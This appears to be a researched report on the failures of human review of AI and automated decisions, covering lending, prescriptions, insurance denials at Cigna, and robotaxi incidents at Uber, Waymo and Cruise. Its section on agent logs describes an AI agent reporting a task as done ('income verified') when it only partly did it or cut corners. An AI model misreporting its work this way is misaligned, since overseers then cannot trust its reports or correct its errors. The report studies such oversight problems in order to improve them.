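| Notes explain a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Notes are long | +0.5 |
| Notes describe the borrower's suppliers or customers | +0.5 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Approval came during the busiest hours | −0.2 |
| Approval came in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |
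| Approval came in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Interest rate was no higher than the sales employee suggested | −0.9 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |

The notes show what officers learned from the meetings. One applicant had a pending court case, which might look like a risk in a database, but the officer noted that the applicant was the plaintiff. Another applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest.

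The researchers adjusted for differences between officers, industries and months, but these findings are still correlations. An officer may write a long note because the information is valuable or because the borrower is obviously sound and easy to write about.

In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated loan officers, giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans over the previous 12 months. Afterwards, several kinds of information in the notes were associated with larger gains. Approvals made late on Fridays or for people from the officer's home town were no longer detectably worse. But officers who had fallen behind their colleagues still did worse, and complex cases and tiredness reduced profits more than before. The company had no comparison group, so other changes during the year could explain some of this.

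The results give managers a reason to consider when reviews happen as well as who does them. Sending the hardest files to a reviewer at 4:30 p.m. is likely to lose much of the benefit of human review.

### What Utah's prescription pilots can show

Utah is letting companies reduce human review as their AI systems build up a record. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice.

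Suppose that the physician finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance that n cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI makes no mistakes, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3% after 100 patients and about 0.6% after 500. An AI with a true error rate of 3% would still have nearly a 5% chance of getting through a first stage of 100 patients without a mistake.

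| Patients reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if the physician finds no errors | If the physician finds one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only 60% of errors, a clean record for 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 5%, and a clean record for 500 patients is compatible with a rate of about 1%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the AI stays the same. After a major software update, the earlier cases provide little evidence about the new version.

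Even 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If the AI does something dangerous once in 1,000 cases, there is only a 39% chance that it will do so in the first 500. The first two stages can therefore rule out a system that makes frequent errors, but the state has to rely on the short list of treatments to limit the damage from rare ones.

The weekly sample has a different purpose, which is to detect whether the AI gets worse. Its value depends on its size. If a physician checks 20 cases a week and the error rate rises to 2%, the chance of seeing at least one error is 33% in the first week and 70% within three weeks. A patient who reports a bad reaction may well alert the company sooner.

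In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Politico reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they find no errors in a class, the highest plausible error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible because an AI could be reliable with blood pressure tablets but not with antidepressants, and a single total might hide the difference.

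### Medicare's first results

The first results from Medicare's WISeR pilot are about volume and delay. Brown University reported a fall in use of the covered services, and CMS described backlogs in its letters to contractors. These results do not show whether the reviewers' refusals were right.

To judge how well insurers' clinicians review refusals, outsiders would need to know how many refused requests doctors resubmitted, how many of those succeeded, and why. A high success rate could mean that the first refusals were wrong, or only that doctors had forgotten to attach a document. Outsiders would also need to know what happened to patients who gave up. Records of how long clinicians spent on each refusal would help too, since they could show whether clinicians signed refusals in bulk, as journalists reported at the insurer Cigna.

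### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Records from Polish hospitals give some support to Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills when machines take over their work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths during camera examinations of the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations.

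The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose that much skill, and the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. Still, a hospital that expects its doctors to cope when the AI fails should regularly measure how well they work without it.

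### What seven driverless-car companies told a senator

In transport, companies hold most of the relevant records and have published few of them. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, describes their replies.

All seven companies use remote staff. These staff, including Waymo's, generally advise the software and leave the steering and braking to it, but Tesla's can also take control and drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Several companies said that a vehicle typically pulls over and stops if it cannot reach its remote staff in time.

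#### Location and qualifications

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants outside the United States. About half of its assistants work overseas, and the company has confirmed that it has staff in the Philippines. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driving licence but not a US one. At the other companies, every assistant has a US licence except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

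Markey's office considers Waymo's policy an unprecedented safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The incident casts doubt on all seven companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. It is weaker evidence about licences, because Markey's office does not know whether the worker had a US licence. Waymo could help settle the question by comparing the error rates of its US and overseas staff on similar requests.

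#### Link delay

The companies' figures for the delay between vehicle and staff vary widely. A dash means that Markey's office gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay in one direction | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 0.10–0.14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Motional | 0.30 seconds to staff, 0.08 seconds back | – |
| Nuro | 0.20 seconds | – |
| Waymo | 0.15 seconds for US staff, 0.25 seconds for overseas staff | – |
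| Zoox | – | 0.33 seconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office argues that such delays could leave staff giving outdated guidance in an emergency, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research concerned people steering a vehicle through a video link. For a worker advising a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than the several seconds they need to understand the scene. Even a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel only one metre during Waymo's additional overseas delay.

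The research is most relevant to Tesla, whose staff can drive the car themselves. Tesla did not disclose its delay, but the speed limit reduces the risk, since a car at 10 miles per hour travels only about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

#### How often staff intervene

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey's office does not give the companies' reasons, but accuses them of hiding their vehicles' true level of autonomy from the public.

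Waymo has about 70 assistants for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which roughly limits how often the cars can get human help. If each request takes a minute, 70 people can handle at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. The real average must be lower, because a queue would keep growing if staff were busy every minute. If only half of the cars are on the road, the limit for each of them doubles to 2.8. This staffing is too low for constant human guidance, but it is consistent with each car needing help once an hour or once a week.

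The ratio of 43 cars to one person also is not directly comparable to the five to seven cars with which people monitored best in the experiment, because Waymo's assistants do not have to watch every car.

A single intervention rate would be easy to misread, because a car that requests confirmation at every dark traffic light will have a higher rate than one that drives through without confirmation, but may be safer. To judge the quality of remote assistance, a regulator would need to know how many requests cars made per mile for each type of problem, how long they waited, how often the answer changed what the car did, and how often the answer was wrong. It could also use the waiting times and the peak number of requests to estimate how many staff a company would need in another power cut like the one in San Francisco.

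## Cases in which human review failed or was absent

Operating records rarely show what a reviewer knew when a decision went wrong. Lawsuits and accident investigations sometimes do, because lawyers and investigators can demand internal messages, video and logs. In each of the four cases below, somebody was supposed to be able to stop the mistake, but some of the facts are better established than others. Federal investigators established what happened in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. The facts about Waymo's freeway incidents come from a regulator and the company's recall documents. The student lender Earnest settled a state's allegations without admitting them, and the health insurer Cigna is still fighting its case in court.

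### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described a system at Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked the test or treatment on a doctor's bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was on the list, Cigna could pay automatically. Otherwise the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who had to sign any refusal on medical grounds. Formally, a doctor therefore reviewed every such refusal before it was issued, as many states require.

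Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours.

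Cigna also gave the doctors a reason to hurry by sending them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in the company's reviews of individual cases. Debby Day, a former medical director, said she kept finding errors in files nurses had prepared, and that her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, preventing a likely refusal.

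Batch signing also made small claims worth refusing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals and save $2.4 million a year. That is about $135 a refusal, less than the cost of an ordinary review. Laws that allow only doctors to refuse claims no longer discourage refusals if a doctor's signature costs almost nothing.

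The remaining safeguard was an appeal, which Cigna expected only 5% of people to file. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had looked at the case individually, so giving reviewers more time would not have been enough by itself to prevent the error.

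#### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx matches codes and is neither AI nor an algorithm. It said the process speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, denies nobody care because it runs after treatment, and leaves most patients with no extra cost. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

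A doctor can sign a denial based on a code mismatch as quickly as one based on a model's prediction, so whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for judging the review. Cigna's stronger argument is that a doctor adds little when a sound rule and a correct code already decide the claim. But a doctor who sees only the code cannot tell whether it is correct or whether the patient is an exception to the rule.

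Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in the interests of members of employers' health plans and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The judge dismissed a third claim, for the unpaid benefits themselves, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Courthouse News quotes his view that a process in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

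By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to its *Joint Stipulation* with the plaintiffs (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action run until March 2027. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, and patients have also sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital.

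### Earnest's underwriters and models

Reviewers at Earnest, a student lender, seem to have overridden its software without any control, whereas those at Cigna almost never departed from theirs. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accused Earnest of failing to limit the risk that its AI underwriting would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. Their agreement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations.

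Earnest's models scored each application, then recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policy, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception. The state alleges that until 2018 ordinary underwriters could in practice override the models on both approvals and rates. For example, an underwriter could give someone with a job at a top law firm a better rate than the models recommended.

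Earnest had no written policy on making these exceptions and no practice of recording them. Staff had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to balance them. In internal messages, underwriters were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants with similar finances received different decisions. Without records, a manager could not have calculated the override rate or checked whether the overrides reduced defaults or favoured particular groups.

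#### What Earnest did not test

The state also alleges that Earnest did not test its models, including their inputs, or its underwriters' decisions for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces worse results for one group. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended. According to the state, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. An underwriter reading one file would have seen only a plausible fact about the applicant's college, not the difference between groups.

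The state alleges that the company designed a later model at least partly to reproduce decisions on the earlier loans. If so, the model could have picked up the underwriters' unrecorded preferences, which would then have appeared to come from the model itself.

Some applicants received no human review. Until June 2023, a rule automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before anybody assessed whether they could repay. In other cases, when software failed to generate a specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the applicant.

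Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. In the settlement, it agreed to test its models and automatic rejection rules every year and after events such as model updates. It must also control overrides, keep records of underwriters' decisions for at least four years, and report to the state annually. The agreement does not require a person to read every application, and it allows Earnest to stop using underwriters' judgement altogether. The state's remedy is therefore mostly system-level review of both the models and the people who override them.

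### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, a form of live monitoring with full power to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

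The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) and was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to prevent braking for false alarms. The alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg.

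Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. That left the operator as the only protection against a software error. She looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip and looked up about one second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

#### How Uber supervised its operators

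Uber banned the operators of its self-driving test cars from using phones while driving and recorded them on camera, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that managers rarely watched the recordings. A few months before the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have told the first to put the phone away. The remaining operator also had to check messages on a screen and tag events for engineers, which required looking away from the road.

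The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

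#### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how people can blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

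The legal outcome in Arizona fits this description fairly well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had not chosen the one-second delay, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or removed the second operator.

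But Elish's concept concerns people with limited control, and this operator had a working brake pedal and steering wheel. She could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, and she had broken a rule that she knew. She did, however, have little control over the conditions that made inattention likely. A company that relies on passive monitoring should expect lapses and check for them.

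The concept fits the safety board's report less well, because the board blamed the company and the state as well as the operator. How much blame an operator receives therefore depends partly on who investigates. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed an offence, whereas a safety board can also criticise a staffing decision.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

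Waymo's software determines when to request advice from remote staff, on freeways as on city streets. The company can also change the software or suspend service, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict Waymo's permit.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had passed signs announcing closed ramps. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) counts more than a dozen incidents and describes a software update. Freeway rides resumed in late July (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

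The problem then returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

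On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both passenger rides and testing. It called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety and noted that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the incidents in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order became public on 17 November.

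#### Who carried out the review

In November the regulator acted before Waymo did. Waymo was still running cars on freeways when the incidents of 9 November occurred, three days after the encounter with the patrol cars. After the order, Waymo went further than California required. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it withdrew from freeways in every market. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

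Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. That figure counts every car with the affected software, not just those that had entered a closed lane. The first recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. The second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed in software before filing the recall.

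The company had therefore conducted a system-level review in May and June, but its fix failed. The public record does not establish why. The company may have tested the update only on closures with layouts similar to the earlier ones.

It is also not publicly known what remote staff did in the November incidents. The software may have treated the closed lanes as open and never requested help, in which case more or better remote staff would have made no difference. Or a car may have requested help and received bad advice, as in the school bus incident that Markey's office cited. Waymo should be able to determine from its logs which explanation is right. The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban concern what the cars can detect, which suggests that the agency does not see remote assistance as the solution.

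### Why the reviews failed

Reviewers can fail because they have too little time, information, authority or incentive, or because the review comes at the wrong point in the workflow. Most of the cases in this section involve more than one of these causes.

| Case | Review on paper | Main reasons it failed | Standing of the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigna | A doctor approves each refusal | No time, no information and an incentive to be fast | Internal documents and former staff; Cigna disputes them, and the trial is pending |
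| Earnest | Senior staff approve exceptions to the model | Review in the wrong place, with no testing across applicants; no information for staff who explained refusals | State's allegations, settled without admission |
| Uber | An operator watches the road and can brake | Little incentive to stay attentive, because managers rarely checked; no time once the alert sounded | Official findings |
| Waymo | Remote staff advise when the car asks; company and regulator review the fleet | Probably review in the wrong place | Incidents documented by company and regulator; role of remote staff not established |

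To change the outcome, Cigna would have had to give its doctors more time per claim, have them open the files and change the monthly scorecard, all at once. Five minutes a claim would have achieved little if the doctors still saw only codes. Opening the files would have helped more, but a doctor who did so would have fallen behind on the scorecard.

At Uber, an earlier alert from the software would have given the distracted operator a chance to react. Regular checks of the recordings of operators might also have deterred her from using her phone. Because these measures address different failures, an organisation that relies on one person to prevent a death has reason to adopt both.

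Lack of authority was not the main problem in any of the four cases. Uber's operator could brake, and Cigna's doctors could presumably decline to sign. Earnest's underwriters had more authority than the written policy gave them. Rules on human oversight often require that reviewers be able to override a system, but Earnest's case suggests that an organisation must also record how they use that power.

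Placing human review at the wrong point is the hardest failure to notice from inside the workflow, because it can happen even when everyone does their job properly. An underwriter can assess each file carefully while a model penalises applicants from certain colleges. A remote worker can promptly answer every request for help from a self-driving car, but the car won't send a request when it has high confidence in a wrong decision. Adding reviewers at the same point would cost money without correcting the error.

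### What these cases cannot show about rates

Journalists, prosecutors and regulators picked out these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often human review fails. Many of the 300,000 claims Cigna refused may have been for unnecessary tests or had the wrong code, so the refusals can't all be counted as errors. ProPublica also could not establish how many other claims the system approved. To estimate an error rate, independent doctors would have to review the files for a random sample of the refusals.

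Counting incidents is not enough either. Calculating a rate from Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November would require the miles its cars drove on freeways or the number of closures they met. The company's figure of more than half a million trips a week can't replace these because it covers surface streets. Even with the right mileage, the rate would be imprecise, since eleven independent incidents would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of about 5 to 20 over the same distance. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The count also relies on the company's records, and California accused another robotaxi firm, Cruise, of withholding information about a crash in 2023.

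Successful reviews are less likely to become public, because when an operator brakes in time or a doctor corrects a file, there is usually no lawsuit, recall or news story. The correction to the newborn's file became public only because the doctor who made it later spoke to reporters about her employer.

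## Reports to managers, regulators and the public

Lawsuits and accident investigations reveal individual failures, but only the organisation that runs a system can count all its decisions. Managers, regulators and the public therefore depend on that organisation's reports. They can act on a report only if it shows what is going wrong and who has the power to change it.

### What a useful report contains

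Suppose a lender's AI proposed 10,000 refusals last month and staff reviewed them all. The table uses invented figures to sketch a report that the head of lending could act on.

| Item | Entry in the report | What the reader can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 10,000 proposed refusals, all reviewed | Turn counts into rates |
| Errors found by independent checks | 8 wrongful refusals in a random 100 that reviewers had accepted | Estimate how many errors reviewers miss |
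| Overrides and their results | 200 refusals overturned; a second check agreed with all 200 | See whether reviewers' changes are right |
| Severity | 2 of the 8 errors cost the applicant a house purchase | Deal with the worst errors first |
| Time to correction | Half of the 8 applicants waited more than 19 days | Judge how much harm a correction can still undo |
| Person responsible | Head of credit models, who can switch off automatic reading of payslips | Know whom to ask for a change |

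Without the last entry, the report may reach only people who cannot fix the cause. The reviewers' team leader can give them more training, but that will not repair software that misreads payslips. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, the staff who examine results across many cases have the authority to suspend or restrict the AI and to order retraining.

Gaube and colleagues also warn that monitoring is less effective when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. For example, a lender may record overrides in its loan software and complaints in another department's files, so nobody notices that both rose after the same update.

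### Why an override rate misleads

The override rate is easy to collect because the software already records every change. But it leaves out the errors that reviewers missed and counts bad overrides together with good ones. In each column below, reviewers overturned 200 of 10,000 decisions.

| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Inaccurate AI, careless reviewers | Accurate AI, harmful reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
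| Errors the AI made | 210 | 1,000 | 210 |
| Errors reviewers corrected | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Errors reviewers missed | 10 | 800 | 160 |
| Right decisions reviewers overturned | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 800 | 310 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The careful reviewers catch 95% of the errors and the careless ones catch 20%. The harmful reviewers leave 100 more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone. Looking for staff who approve everything, as financial supervisors advise, would not tell these groups apart, because they all overturn the same number of decisions.

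One way to tell careful reviewers from careless ones is to slip test cases with known answers into their queue. If 50 files contain a deliberate error, the careful reviewers should catch about 48 and the careless ones about 10, or 20%. This catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors the AI made. If reviewers who catch 20% of errors corrected 200, the AI must have made about 1,000. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test files resemble real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and reviewers who recognise a test will try harder.

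In blind re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of real accepted cases again, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. In a sample of 100, the second reviewer has about a 90% chance of finding no errors if the first reviewers were careful, but should find about eight if they were careless.

A sample of 100 files is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to track modest changes. If the second reviewer finds eight errors in 100 files, the 95% confidence interval for the share of files with a missed error is about 3.5% to 15%. The second reviewer also needs the original documents rather than the AI's summary of them. The firm should also recheck a sample of overrides to identify the harmful reviewers, because three-quarters of those reviewers' overrides are wrong.

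### What an agent's log should record

A log for a scoring model can consist of the applicant's data, the model version, the score and the time. For an agent, such a short log would leave out most of the steps that could do harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a chain of records that runs from the source data, through what the agent retrieved, inferred, recommended and decided, to the action it took and the effect. Each handoff between agents gets its own entry.

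If a loan agent misreads a payslip, writes to the employer and drafts a refusal, a prediction log would show a score and the word "refuse". An action log would also show which document the agent opened, what salary it extracted and when it wrote to the employer. A manager could use these details to look for other applicants whose payslips were misread and to write to the employers the agent had contacted.

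Someone overseeing an agent while it works also needs to know what it will do next. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, suggests that clinicians may need to see the actions an agent has already taken, its planned next steps and the conditions under which it will escalate or stop. A nurse who sees only "referral recommended" may not realise that the agent has already booked the appointment.

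A complete log can also show who found and fixed a mistake. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments that AI agents ran towards goals set by people. The researchers kept full transcripts of what people and agents wrote to one another. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. A log with a single "approved by" field would have omitted most of this. A bank or hospital that kept such transcripts would have to restrict access to them, because they would contain customers' or patients' private details.

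### What summaries leave out

No manager can read the full logs of thousands of cases, so reports have to condense them. But an average can hide an important error. Suppose an AI is wrong about 1% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 11% of 1,000 self-employed ones. A report that gives only the overall error rate of 2% will hide the higher rate among self-employed applicants. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of masking, along with incomplete logs, among the ways a hospital's monitoring tools can fail.

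Summaries of single cases can mislead too. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on overseeing agents, warns that an agent may appear to have succeeded when it has only partly done so, because it lost track of key information or cut corners to finish the task. For example, an agent might report "income verified" after reading the payslip, although the employer never replied. A better summary would list the steps that failed or that the agent skipped, and link to the documents. Building that list from the records of the software that carries out the agent's actions would be safer than relying on the agent's own account.

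More detail does not always help overseers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that overseers must keep an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the traces of actions that agents give to the people checking them, and found that participants became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. A firm that chooses a dashboard by asking supervisors how confident they feel could therefore pick one that does not help them find errors.

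Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh (2026) investigated how information abstraction (condensing details into a higher-level picture) and dependence on AI affect people who supervise decision-making teams. In a bank, the two could compound each other. If underwriters work from an AI's summaries, a head of lending who reads a summary of their decisions is two steps removed from original documents such as payslips.

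### What Cruise left out

Regulators face the same difficulty, and a company may also leave damaging facts out of its report. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour (11 km/h).

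Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Some of the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, planning instead to let the video show it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, later found that internet problems had disrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.

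California's DMV said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. In its agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

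Those penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

The missing fact was what the car did after the first impact, so a form could have given the correct date, place and injury and still misled its reader. A regulator that relies on a company's account needs a way to check it, such as the complete video and vehicle data. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it had, how many miles they drove and any significant software changes.

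### The US crash-reporting order

Cruise had filed its written reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. Until then, according to NHTSA, timely crash notices had been limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers crashes on US public roads in which the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the type of automation.

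| Outcome of the crash | Conditional or full automation | Partial automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000, with none of the above | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
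| Smaller property damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news story or lawsuit it has not verified. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

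The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 case for keeping the order, NHTSA explains that this deadline forced companies to have staff available at weekends, though the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious crash anyway. Cruise's staff did so but failed to mention the dragging, so early contact is a poor substitute for a complete written account.

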